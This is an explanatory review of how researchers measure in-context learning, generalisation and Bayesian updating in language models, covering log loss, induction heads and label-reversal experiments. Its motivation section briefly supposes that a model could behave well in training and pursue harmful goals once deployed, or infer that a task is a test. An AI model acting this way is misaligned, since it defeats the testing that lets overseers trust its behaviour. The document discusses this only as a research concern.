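# Measuring in-context learning, out-of-distribution generalisation and Bayesian updating in large language models

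## Three capabilities and what it takes to measure them

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Safety researchers want to know whether a model learns from what a user gives it (in-context learning), whether its behaviour carries over to situations unlike those it was trained on (out-of-distribution generalisation), and whether it revises its beliefs as the evidence warrants (Bayesian updating). Each capability has several competing definitions, and a model can do well by one and badly by another.

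An office worker pastes four customer emails into a chat window, each followed by a code from the firm's own filing system, and then a fifth email without a code. The codes were not in the model's training data. If the model gives the fifth email the right code, it has learned the system from the four examples, which is called in-context learning. The improvement comes from the context, all the text available to the model when it produces its next word, and the model itself does not change.

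Out-of-distribution generalisation means that a model's trained behaviour carries over to inputs from a different distribution than its training data. Suppose a bank trains its assistant on English conversations to keep account details private. The assistant generalises if it still keeps them private when a customer asks in Welsh or hides the request in computer code. What "a different distribution" means for a very large model is disputed.

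Bayesian updating concerns degrees of belief, or credences. Suppose a driver tells a model that her car won't start, and the model puts the chance of a flat battery at 60%. She then adds that the headlights are bright. Headlights are seldom bright when the battery is flat, so the model should lower its estimate, and Bayes' rule determines by how much.

### Why safety researchers care

Developers test a model before release, but the prompts keep changing afterwards, and a model that learns from its prompt can change its behaviour in response. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), warns that safety guarantees from training are worth little if they no longer hold after a week of use. It adds that many toxic behaviours emerge only after long interactions with a user.

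Training data fix a model's behaviour only on the inputs they contain, which is why its behaviour in new situations is a worry. Infinitely many functions agree on those inputs and differ elsewhere. The function a model learns depends on what UK AISI calls its inductive biases, the tendencies that come from its architecture, training procedure and the order of its data. In the worst case, a model could behave well throughout training and pursue harmful goals once in use.

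A model that updates its beliefs by the rules of probability is easier to predict, because an observer who knows its starting credences and sees its evidence can work out what it will believe next. But the same skill also lets the model infer things nobody told it, such as that the user is probably a child, or that the task is a test because a file contains an oddly convenient password. How closely scores on the measures track such behaviour is a separate empirical question.

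### Tokens, probabilities and log loss

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a context, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. These probabilities add up to 1 and form a probability distribution over the next token. After "The capital of France is", a model might give 0.80 to "Paris" and 0.05 to "a", and spread the remaining 0.15 over tens of thousands of other tokens. To write text, the software picks a token from this distribution, adds it to the context and repeats the process.

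Log loss scores such a prediction as minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, so lower is better. With natural logarithms, the model above has a log loss of 0.22 if the next token is "Paris" and 3.00 if it is "a". A model that is certain of the right token scores 0, and one that spreads its probability evenly over 50,000 tokens scores 10.8 whichever token comes next. For a longer passage, researchers average the log loss over the tokens and often call the result cross-entropy loss.

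A forecaster minimises expected log loss by reporting the true probabilities. If a coin lands heads three times in four, always forecasting a 0.75 chance of heads gives an average log loss of 0.562, while always forecasting 0.5 gives 0.693. The difference of 0.131 is the KL divergence, the extra log loss to expect from predicting with one distribution when another is correct.

Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, adjusts a model's weights (the billions of numbers inside it) to lower its log loss on a vast collection of text. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) describes how researchers traditionally judged the result by splitting one body of data in two, training on one part and measuring prediction on the other. This tests a model on the distribution it trained on. Fine-tuning comes later and uses far less data, often examples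 of good answers or people's ratings of answers. Most AI companies rely on it to make their models behave safely. It also shifts the model's probabilities, so they are no longer simply predictions of ordinary text.

### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule says how a credence in a hypothesis H should change on learning evidence E:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

P(H) is the prior, the credence before the evidence. P(H | E) is the posterior, the credence after it. P(E | H) is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and P(E) is its overall probability, averaged across the hypotheses being considered.

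Suppose a coin is either fair or lands heads 3/4 of the time, and the two hypotheses start out equally likely. The first flip lands heads. The overall probability of heads was 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.625, so the posterior probability that the coin is biased is 0.75 × 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.6, up from 0.5.

The odds form makes repeated updating easier:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other, here 0.75 / 0.5 = 1.5. Multiplying even odds of 1 by this ratio gives odds of 1.5, which is again a probability of 0.6. A second head multiplies the odds by 1.5 to give 2.25, a probability of 0.69. A tail instead of the second head would halve the odds of 1.5 to 0.75, a probability of 0.43. A hypothesis with a prior of zero stays at zero, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still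 zero.

A credence about the coin also yields a prediction about the next flip. Before any flips, the probability of heads is 0.625; after one head it is 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.65. Someone who sees only the predictions can therefore look for evidence of updating in them, and several measures for language models rely on this.

### From a capability to a number

Researchers cannot measure a capability directly, so they need an operational definition, a rule that turns the abstract capability into a task, a procedure and a number. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with GSM8K, a standard test, or benchmark, for models. The capability is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer word problems from grade-school maths, and the number is the share of answers that exactly match the key.

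Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the capability it is said to measure. Critics of AI benchmarks took the idea from psychology, which also studies traits that can't be observed directly, such as openness. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argued that any benchmark is finite, specific and tied to a context, so a high score cannot demonstrate "general" language or visual understanding.

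Philosophers disagree about what validity is. On one account, the capability must exist inside the test-taker and cause the scores. On another, the evidence must support the way people interpret and use the scores. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, defends an older view, from the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, that a capability gets its meaning from its expected relations to other capabilities. For example, reasoning scores should rise with working memory scores and be independent of emotional intelligence scores. This view suits language models because researchers can apply it without settling what goes on inside them, and can give the same model as many tests as they like.

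Bean and colleagues examined how far published benchmarks meet such standards. They began with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences, three in machine learning (2018 to 2024) and three in language processing (2020 to 2024). A keyword search reduced these to 2,189 and a small language model reduced them further to 522, which 29 expert reviewers read, keeping 445. The reviewers answered 21 questions about each article, covering what the benchmark was meant to measure, its tasks, its scoring and its authors' claims. Two reviewers independently coded a sample of 46 articles and agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), so small differences between the percentages mean little.

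| What the reviewers looked for | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| A definition of the capability or application | 78.2% |
| Evidence that the benchmark is a valid measure | 53.4% |
| A comparison with other benchmarks of similar things | 35.2% |
| Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

Even when definitions were given, they often concerned something whose meaning is contested. The share was 47.8% according to the main text, but slightly above half according to the raw tallies in the appendix (225 contested, 203 agreed). Fewer than one benchmark in ten used complete real-world tasks, and 12.3% took their items solely from datasets that were easy to get.

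Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark designers define what they measure, keep other skills out of the score, choose representative items, admit the limits of reused data, prepare for contamination, use statistics to compare models, analyse the errors and justify the benchmark's validity. Contamination means that test items, or close relatives of them, were in the training data. It matters here because a model that has memorised a task can look exactly like one that has just learned it from the prompt. GSM8K shows this danger, since models scored markedly lower on newly written problems of the same kind. In *When high scores don’t mean high intelligence*, Bean reports that one academic reviewer of the study said the recommendations amount to "well-known practices for writing a valid scientific paper". That seems fair, and it makes the 16% figure more striking. The survey leaves out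 benchmarks that AI companies release without going through a conference.

A checklist can show that a designer took care. It can't show that two tests measure the same thing, and for that one needs scores from many models. Kearns, who also worked on the review, tried to supply the missing arithmetic with a method from psychology, the latent factor model:

x = L f + e

Here x is the list of a model's test scores, f is a shorter list of hidden capabilities, L gives how strongly each test depends on each capability, and e is error specific to each test. Two tests of the same capability should both depend on it strongly (convergent validity), and a test of something else should depend on it less (discriminant validity).

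The data were scores for 4,395 openly available models on 19 sets of reasoning and language puzzles. The standard method found one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variance that the tests shared and rose with the number of weights in the model. Kearns concludes that this factor is largely a stand-in for size. He therefore built a "structured capabilities model", in which size affects the capabilities and scores follow an S-shaped curve as capabilities grow. This split the dominant factor into three, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. But a version with the S-shaped curve and no term for size gave almost the same split, so the split seems to come mostly from the curve. The new factors also still rise with size.

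Kearns also checked whether the estimated capabilities predict scores on a puzzle set left out of the analysis. His model had a smaller error than the main existing method on 12 of the 19 sets, and its average error was 1.16 against 1.47. The difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and a single puzzle set accounts for about 70% of it. Kearns makes a good case that model size can be mistaken for a capability, but his evidence that construct validity can yet be measured reliably is much weaker.

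### What a good definition should do

A good operational definition distinguishes a capability from similar behaviours. For example, a model might give heads a probability of 0.8 whenever the last flip was heads. If the coin above lands heads a second time, this model's log loss on that flip is 0.22, compared with 0.43 for exact Bayesian updating. Averaged over many such coins, however, the model's loss is 0.71, compared with 0.65 for exact updating. A tester who looked only at a few flips that happened to repeat would mistake the model's habit of predicting repetition for excellent updating.

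Real benchmarks also mix related capabilities. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared how the benchmarks ranked them. Reasoning tests agreed with knowledge tests about as well as they agreed with each other. When scored by accuracy, BBQ, a popular test of social bias, ranked models more like a reasoning test than like other bias tests. In a typical item, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym and must answer who is strong. The correct answer is "not answerable", and a model may miss it through prejudice or poor reasoning. However, tests can be designed to separate related behaviours. Designers created tests of over-refusal (turning down harmless requests) because refusal tests could not detect it, and in these data the two kinds of test were more clearly distinct than any other pair.

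A tester must also be able to compute the defined quantity on the model being tested. Log loss requires the model's probabilities, and many commercial services return only text. This may partly explain why *Measuring what Matters* recorded 422 metrics that need only a model's outputs and 32 that need deeper access. Other quantities can't be computed even with full access to the weights. A tester can't measure how far a prompt lies from the training data if the developer hasn't disclosed that data, or calculate the correct posterior without knowing the process that produced the evidence. Both are easy to compute for a small model that a researcher has trained on data she generated herself.

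Finally, reasonable variants of the definition should give similar results. Suppose that examples in the prompt lower one model's log loss from 4.0 to 3.0 and another's from 2.0 to 1.2. The first model has learned more if we measure the absolute drop, but the second has learned more if we measure the percentage drop. Details that look trivial can matter as much. The research group Epoch AI found that one model scored from 74% to 80% on the same science test depending on the settings, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*. In the comparison by Desai and colleagues, sharing a scoring format predicted agreement between two benchmarks better than being meant to measure the same thing.

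When variants of a test give different results, one of them may be faulty, or the single name may cover several capabilities. Freiesleben would suspect the tests first, because benchmark design is young. Desai and colleagues are more cautious about safety concepts such as bias, which may well have several dimensions that need not vary together. Bayesian updating has an advantage over both bias and reasoning because probability theory determines the exact right answer from the prior and the likelihoods, though these are hard to establish for a large model.

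## In-context learning as falling prediction error

On the broadest definition, a model learns in context if it predicts later tokens better than earlier ones. A reader halfway through a detective novel can guess the next word more easily than a reader on the first line, because they know the characters and are used to the author's style. Similarly, a language model's log loss usually falls over the course of a document, even though its weights stay fixed.

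To see this, researchers take many documents and average the model's log loss separately at each position k:

L(k) = average over documents of −log p(token k | tokens 1 to k − 1)

### The in-context learning score

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, reduced this curve to a single number:

in-context learning score = L(500) − L(50)

The two positions are somewhat arbitrary. The first 50 tokens are usually enough for a model to identify the language and the type of document, so the score leaves out the easy gains from doing so.

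Because loss falls, the score is negative, and a more negative score means more learning. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) keeps this sign, so learning appears in its graphs as a drop. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) reverses the subtraction and calls the result "token-loss difference" to avoid confusion with learning tasks from examples. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) also reverses the sign, and it averages the loss over positions 40 to 60 and 490 to 510 so that one odd position can't distort the result. Olsson and colleagues themselves report their results as positive numbers. The scores below are positive too, so higher means more learning.

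Suppose one model's loss falls from 3.0 at token 50 to 2.6 at token 500, and another's falls from 2.5 to 2.1. Both losses fall by 0.4, so the models get the same score, even though the second model predicts better at token 50 than the first does at token 500. Whatever the starting loss, a drop of 0.4 nats (the unit of log loss with natural logarithms) means the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at token 500 as at token 50.

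The score can also fall without the model getting worse at prediction. If further training lowers the second model's loss at token 50 to 2.3 and leaves its loss at token 500 unchanged, its score halves to 0.2.

### Induction heads

Most large language models are transformers, networks whose layers contain components called attention heads. For each token, an attention head assigns weights to the tokens up to that point and passes on information from the heavily weighted ones. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. If "Mrs Dursley" has appeared in a text and "Mrs" appears again, an induction head raises the probability of "Dursley".

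In the simplest case this takes two heads in different layers. The earlier head adds to each token a record of the token before it, so "Dursley" is marked as preceded by "Mrs". When "Mrs" comes up again, the induction head matches it to that record, gives most of its weight to "Dursley" and copies it into the prediction. The rule works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training.

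Researchers find induction heads by giving a model a random sequence of tokens, often 50 long, followed by the same sequence again. Because the tokens are random, knowledge of ordinary language doesn't help the model predict them. A head's prefix-matching score is the average share of its attention, during the repeat, that goes to the token that came right after the current token's earlier occurrence.

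Olsson and colleagues analysed 34 transformers at many points in their training. In models with more than one layer, the in-context learning score jumped from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. Induction heads formed in the same period, and the training loss showed a visible bump. One-layer models formed no induction heads and never learned much in context. On the opening of the first Harry Potter novel, models were better after the jump at completing "The Dursleys", which recurs, but worse at completing the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

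Induction heads and the jump in in-context learning appear at the same time, which is weak evidence that the heads cause the jump, since another change, such as a new ability to combine layers, could have produced both. Olsson and colleagues therefore altered the architecture so that a single layer could do the matching. One-layer models then showed the jump, and two-layer models showed it earlier. They also removed individual heads from small trained models. In the attention-only models, almost all the in-context learning came from induction heads.

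They did not run such removals on their large models, which go up to 13 billion parameters (weights). Yin and Steinhardt partly filled this gap by removing heads from 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads lowered the score more than removing function-vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task in the prompt. But the difference shrank as models grew. Induction heads clearly contribute to the score at these sizes, but it is uncertain how much of the score they explain in the largest models.

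Hoogland and colleagues followed one small two-layer model more closely. It first learned which tokens commonly follow which, then common longer phrases, and only then formed the two parts of the induction mechanism. The score improved after that.

When this happens depends on the training set-up. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, varied the batch size B (the number of passages a model processes before each adjustment of its weights) and the passage length C in tokens. They fitted this rule:

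training tokens before induction heads form ≈ 574,000 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

For passages of 1,024 tokens, the rule gives about 46 million training tokens with a batch size of 16 and about 407 million with a batch size of 512. Predicted and observed values correlated at 0.986 across models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and model size made no significant difference. Induction heads did not form when passages had 16 tokens or fewer, or when only 30% of passages contained a repeated pair of tokens.

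### How the score varies with model size

Olsson and colleagues found a score of about 0.4 in every model that had made the jump, from two layers up to 13 billion parameters, even though larger models are better at most things. The choice of positions does not explain the similarity. When they measured the fall in loss from various starting points to the 8,192nd token, the models still differed only slightly, and from some starting points the loss fell more in the small models.

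The larger models predict better at every position, but they gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens. After that, large and small models improve by roughly the same amount. One explanation is that a large model has already learned more about the world in training, so it needs less from the document. Olsson and colleagues add that a fall of 0.4 from a lower starting loss is probably harder to achieve, so models with equal scores could differ in how much they learn from context. Either way, a tester can't use the score to determine which of two very different models makes better use of its context.

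### Why ordinary training makes loss fall

Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, argue that falling loss is a predictable result of ordinary training. Their argument has four steps:

1. The expected loss on a passage is the sum of the expected losses at each position.
2. At each position, the expected loss has a minimum, the entropy, which is the average uncertainty about the next token that remains once all the earlier tokens are known.
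3. If the process generating the text has the same statistics at every position (if it is stationary), more context can't increase the average uncertainty. The minimum therefore falls or stays level from one position to the next.
4. Training pushes the model's loss towards the minimum at every position, so a well-trained model's loss falls wherever more context is informative.

The coin from the previous section is equally likely to be fair or to land heads three times in four. An ideal predictor has an expected loss of 0.662 on the first flip and 0.659 on the second, and its loss approaches 0.628 as the flips reveal which coin it is. The loss has to fall only on average. If the first flip lands tails, for example, the coin is more likely to be fair, and the expected loss on the second flip rises to 0.679.

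Riechers and colleagues tested the argument by training small transformers on artificial sequences for which they could calculate the minimum exactly. The models' losses converged on the predicted curves:

| Training sequences | Loss along the context |
|---|---|
| Flips of a coin with one fixed bias | Stays level |
| 0s and 1s, never two 1s in a row | Reaches its final level after one token |
| 0s and 1s, with an even number of 1s between any two 0s | Approaches its final level exponentially |
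| Flips of a coin drawn afresh for each sequence from a large set of biases | Is about 1/(2k) above its final level after k flips |

In the last case, the loss is about 0.01 nats above its final level after 50 flips and 0.005 after 100.

Another of their experiments shows that neither a bump in the training loss nor a falling loss proves that a model has induction heads. Each training sequence mentioned either Mr Dursley or Mr Wonka, never both, so the first name determined which would appear later. A transformer trained on these sequences showed the familiar bump, but so did a recurrent network, an older design that has no attention heads and therefore can't form induction heads. The two models ended with nearly the same loss at each position.

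Under the same theory, loss can rise even when a model updates correctly. Suppose a model was trained on coins of every possible bias and is now tested only on fair ones. Before any flips, it gives heads a probability of 0.5, which is correct, and its expected loss is 0.693. After one flip, it gives 2/3 to the side that came up, and its expected loss rises to 0.752. The update is right given the model's training, but a tester who used only fair coins and compared these two positions would conclude that the model had failed to learn.

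The argument applies only when the test sequences come from the same distribution as the training data, the model is close to the minimum loss, and the text is roughly stationary. A report that opens with standard wording and ends with a list of serial numbers is not stationary, and it becomes harder to predict as it goes on, however well a model uses the context.

### Whether the score still picks out a capability

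In *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024) defend counting falling loss as in-context learning, even if nearly every well-trained sequence model shows it. They regard learning a task from examples as one narrow kind of in-context learning, alongside following instructions, playing a role, continuing a time series and working out what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big", for example, "it" refers to the trophy, but if "big" becomes "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. A model has to combine several parts of the sentence to work this out. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that more impressive kinds of in-context learning may develop from the need to handle ordinary language like this.

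They require context to lower the loss "non-trivially", meaning that the best predictor that sees all the earlier observations must do better than the best one that sees only the current observation and its position. This rules out text whose later parts are just easier to predict, such as form letters that all end with the same paragraph. The in-context learning score has no such safeguard, because it compares different tokens at different positions. A tester could add one by measuring the loss on the same token twice, once with the full context and once with most of it removed.

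The broad view is a good account of where in-context learning comes from, but a crude measure of it. Olsson and colleagues concede that their definition "fails to isolate specific behaviors of interest". The score averages over thousands of ordinary documents, in which a model can improve its predictions a lot by using repeated names and a consistent topic. A model could score well this way and still fail to learn the office worker's filing codes from four emails.

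The score detects whether a model can use text from further back, and it separates one-layer models from deeper ones. But any model a safety researcher is likely to test can already do this. A more informative measure would be how close a model's loss comes to the lowest possible loss at each position. Researchers can calculate that minimum for coin flips and other artificial sequences, but nobody knows it for natural text.

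### The score alongside other measures

Kapl and colleagues used the score alongside several other tests. They trained three language models on the same 100 billion tokens. The standard model had 36 layers and about 3 billion parameters. The "grown" model began with four layers, and they repeatedly duplicated layers from its middle until it had 36. The "looped" model had 28 distinct layers and ran eight of them twice, which gave it the same depth with fewer parameters.

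| Measure | Grown model against standard | Looped model against standard |
|---|---|---|
| In-context learning score | Higher | Higher |
| Loss at the end of a 4,096-token context | Better | Worse |
| Grade-school maths (GSM8K), eight examples in the prompt | About 7% higher | Slightly higher |
| Nine multiple-choice tests, five examples | 62.9% against 61.3% | 60.5% against 61.3% |
| Nineteen short tasks, ten examples | Higher | About the same |

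By most measures, the grown model makes better use of context than the standard one, but its higher score partly reflects a weak start. The grown and looped models both predict the first few tokens of a document worse than the standard model, which leaves them more room to improve. The grown model catches up only at around token 1,000, so it is still behind at token 500, where the score ends. The looped model hasn't caught up by the end of the context. It has a higher score than the standard model but worse predictions, as in the example with losses of 3.0 and 2.6.

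In a separate test, small models read strings from artificial languages that they had not seen in training. Grown and looped versions predicted the permitted next symbols better than a standard version, although the looped one also had wider layers. This is better evidence of learning from context than the score alone, because the models could not have memorised these languages. Kapl and colleagues trained each kind of large language model only once, so small differences, such as the looped model's lower scores on the multiple-choice tests, may be due to chance.

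The measures diverge most during training. In all three models, the score fell because predictions of early tokens improved more than predictions of later ones, while performance on the nineteen short tasks improved. Olsson and colleagues had found that the score stayed constant after its initial jump. A developer who used the score to choose among saved versions of these models would pick an earlier version that was worse at the tasks.

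Removing attention heads also affected the two measures differently. In all three models, Kapl and colleagues found that removing induction heads lowered the score more than removing function-vector heads did, while the reverse was true for performance on the short tasks. Yin and Steinhardt had found the same pattern and concluded that the score and accuracy at learning tasks from examples "measure two very different things".

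## In-context learning as learning a task from examples

Most studies define in-context learning more narrowly than as falling loss. They say that a model learns in context if labelled examples in its prompt enable it to perform a task that it could not perform without them. The idea goes back to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. Brown and colleagues put solved problems in the prompt, followed by an unsolved one, and let the model continue the text. Researchers call this few-shot learning, and a prompt without examples zero-shot.

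The simplest measure is the gain from k examples:

gain(k) = accuracy with k examples − accuracy with none

Suppose the office worker's filing system has five codes. Without examples, a model can only guess and gets 20% of the emails right. If it gets 80% right after seeing four coded emails, the gain is 60 percentage points. Because the codes are new to the model, this gain must come from learning. For more familiar tasks, a gain can also have another source.

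### Recognising a task and learning one

*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes task recognition from task learning. In task recognition, the model uses the examples only to identify a task it already knows. In task learning, it uses them to learn a new mapping from inputs to labels. Labelling film reviews "positive" or "negative" requires only recognition, since the training data contain many reviews, but the filing codes require learning.

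A model that only recognises tasks bases its predictions on which inputs and labels occur in the examples, and ignores which label belongs to which input. Researchers can therefore separate recognising a task from learning one by changing the labels.

A prompt might contain four reviews: "A delight from start to finish", "Dull and far too long", "I laughed until I cried" and "The worst film of the year". The model must then label a fifth, "A waste of two hours".

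| Test | Labels of the four examples | Answer from recognition alone | Answer from learning alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | positive, negative, positive, negative | negative | negative |
| Random labels | negative, negative, positive, positive | negative | either |
| Reversed labels | negative, positive, negative, positive | negative | positive |
| Invented labels | foo, bar, foo, bar | either | bar |

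When the examples have correct labels, recognising a familiar task and learning the task from the examples lead to the same answer, so an ordinary few-shot test can't distinguish the two abilities. With invented labels such as "foo", a model that can only recognise tasks can only perform at chance, because it hasn't learned in training whether "foo" means good or bad.

Tests that use an artificial function replace the reviews too. For instance, the label might be "foo" when two numbers add up to more than 10 and "bar" otherwise. The examples could then be (9, 4) labelled "foo", (2, 7) labelled "bar", (6, 8) labelled "foo" and (3, 5) labelled "bar", and the correct label for (1, 6) would be "bar". But these four examples also fit other rules, such as "foo if the first number is above 5", so testers need to supply more.

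### Random labels

Early results with random labels suggested that models hardly learn from examples. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested six models, the largest of them GPT-3, on up to 26 sets of classification and multiple-choice questions, with 16 examples in each prompt. Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered scores by only 0 to 5 points. In follow-up tests on two of the models, scores were higher with examples whose labels were all wrong than with no examples. Replacing the example inputs with unrelated sentences had a larger effect, usually lowering scores by 3 to 16 points. Min and colleagues concluded that the examples mainly convey the format, the possible labels and the kind of input.

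Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, repeated the test with newer models and measured probabilities as well as accuracy. Random labels raised the log loss of LLaMa-2-70B on all nine tasks. On film reviews the increase was 0.51 nats, so the model typically gave the right label only 60% as much probability as it did with correct labels. Such a drop may not change accuracy, because a model whose probability for the right label falls from 0.95 to 0.57 still gives the right answer.

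Kossen and colleagues also point out that Min and colleagues used a fixed number of examples, only one model above 20 billion parameters, and some tasks on which models may have performed close to chance anyway. This is a convincing explanation of the earlier result. But a higher loss shows only that a model uses the labels. The model might detect that they are random and spread its probability across the possible labels, without being able to learn a new task.

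They therefore built a task that no model could have seen. They used private messages that two of the authors had sent each other, and the model had to identify who wrote each one. All the LLaMa-2 models did better than guessing and improved with more examples. Of the other models, only one small Falcon model failed.

### Reversed labels

In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) reversed the labels of the examples but scored the answers against the original labels. A model that follows the examples should therefore score below 50%. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% with reversed ones, while small models stayed near or above 50%. Wei and colleagues concluded that only large models can override what they learned in training.

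Kossen and colleagues dispute both parts of this conclusion. In their tests, smaller models also changed their answers. Large models never fully overrode their training. Their predictions remained less certain with reversed labels than with correct ones, and adding more examples to the prompt eventually stopped narrowing the gap. The figures from text-davinci-002 fit this view, since it scored 22.5% and would have scored 9.7% if it had reversed all its answers.

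More recent studies also find partial learning in small models. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters and reported that their "semantic override rate" was zero. This rate counts answers that match both the true label and the reversed one, which is impossible, so it would be zero for any model. More informatively, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct followed the reversed labels on about 52% of film reviews after eight examples, whereas without examples it had labelled over 90% of them correctly. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that all the models it tested could learn reversed labels on tasks about understanding a supplied text, including models with under 1.5 billion parameters and some state-space models, a newer design without attention heads.

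A model can also fail this test even if it can learn from examples. Krishna Kumar's prompts told the model to classify the sentiment of each review, so a model that ignored the reversed examples was still following its instructions. Wei and colleagues found that Google's PaLM models scored as low as 31% with reversed labels, but versions fine-tuned to follow instructions never fell clearly below 50%.

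### Invented labels and artificial functions

Pan and colleagues replaced the labels in 16 datasets with numbers, letters or symbols. They drew a new assignment for every prompt, because models tended to associate even "0" with "negative". Accuracy with these invented labels rose with model size and the number of examples, whereas accuracy with random labels stayed flat. With 16 examples, GPT-3 did as well with invented labels as with the real ones. Small models can thus recognise tasks, while the ability to learn them improves with scale. In *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) found that the two abilities compete during pretraining, and that models with stronger competition did worse at in-context learning.

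Tests with invented labels and tests with reversed labels can rank the same models differently, so one can't substitute for the other. Wei and colleagues found that fine-tuning on instructions raised the smallest PaLM model's accuracy by 9.6 points when the labels were "foo" and "bar", but made PaLM models worse at following reversed labels.

Tests with invented labels are also easier than they look, because a model that can already tell good reviews from bad ones only needs to learn that "foo" means good. Pan and colleagues accept that what they call task learning might be an advanced form of recognition.

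Success on artificial functions is harder to attribute to prior knowledge of the task. Wei and colleagues gave models lists of 16 whole numbers between 1 and 1,000, each labelled by whether the result of a hidden formula exceeded a threshold. After 32 examples, the largest of OpenAI's Codex models scored 19 points above guessing, and the smaller ones scored at most 9 points above.

Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, shows that the choice of labels strongly affects models' answers. Six models with up to 8 billion parameters read eight descriptions of animals, all labelled "cat", and then a description of a dog. At most 12% of their answers favoured "dog" over "cat". A good learner might well answer "cat", since "always answer cat" fits all eight examples, although Liu presents the result as a failure of in-context learning. When the labels were a mixture of five nonsense words, the models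 gave those words 42% to 67% of the probability and "dog" less than 0.2%. This also seems reasonable, since every example had a nonsense word as its label.

In Liu's baseline, Pythia, Llama and Qwen models got 90% to 100% of the answers right with no examples. The six models got only 51% to 86% right with eight examples and balanced labels. The examples seem to have made performance worse, so the task can't show whether the models learn from examples.

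### "Is In-Context Learning Learning?"

de Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, starts from a definition in learning theory, the mathematical study of what algorithms can learn. A learner sees examples drawn from a distribution P. It has learned the task if its error rate stays low on test data E drawn from any other distribution Q:

probability that error(E) ≤ ε is at least 1 − δ

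With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, for example, the learner must have an error rate of at most 10% on at least 95% of test sets. This is stricter than computer scientist Leslie Valiant's original 1984 version, which required a low error only on the distribution that supplied the examples.

De Wynter argues that a prompted language model can meet this definition in principle, because the definition doesn't require a learner to change its weights. To test whether models meet it in practice, de Wynter generated data for nine tasks, mostly from strings of arbitrary symbols, so that the models could not rely on knowledge of ordinary language. De Wynter also added random errors to 5% of the labels to guard against memorisation, which limited a perfect learner to 95% accuracy.

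The models were GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE, and each made 1.89 million predictions. Prompts contained between 0 and 100 examples, and some also included a description of the task, computer code or worked steps. Each task had five test sets, each further than the last from the distribution of the examples. In the task of finding "abcabb", for instance, the average string length grew from 40 to 179 characters.

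The table gives the average score across models for the best prompt, the best average when random words replaced the instructions, and the best result from a conventional learning algorithm such as a decision tree. Guessing would score 50% on every task except the last. "Finite" means a machine with a fixed amount of memory can solve the task in one pass through the input. "Stack" means the machine also needs extra memory in which it can read only the most recent item still stored.

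| Task | Machine | Best prompt | Random-word instructions | Conventional algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find "abcabb" in a string | Finite | 94% | 92% | 87% |
| Check that a path visits every point of a network once | Finite | 89% | 68% | not tested |
| Check a vending machine's final balance | Finite | 81% | 78% | 84% |
| Say whether the number of zeros is even | Finite | 80% | 80% | 95% |
| Check moves that fill a gap in a maze path | Finite | 77% | 74% | not tested |
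| Check the result of operations on a stack | Stack | 73% | 56% | 72% |
| Check a route through a whole maze | Finite | 63% | 54% | not tested |
| Say whether one string is the reverse of another | Stack | 61% | 51% | 72% |
| Calculate a vending machine's balance | Not classified | 16% | 8% | not tested |

The main text of the paper gives slightly different figures for the network task (85%) and for checking the vending machine (83%).

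Accuracy generally rose with more examples and peaked at 50 to 100, far more than the handful that people often assume is enough. Differences between models and between prompts shrank along the way. Several further experiments changed one thing at a time:

- Random words in place of the instructions made little difference on four tasks once there were enough examples. Random words in place of the worked steps reduced average accuracy to 23%, largely because the models' answers no longer had the required format.
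- Shuffling the examples made little difference. Drawing new examples for every question lowered GPT-4o's average from 48% to 43%.
- Examples that all had the same label did not lower GPT-4o's average. This doesn't rule out the behaviour that Liu observed, because a model that always repeats one label scores 50% on a balanced test.
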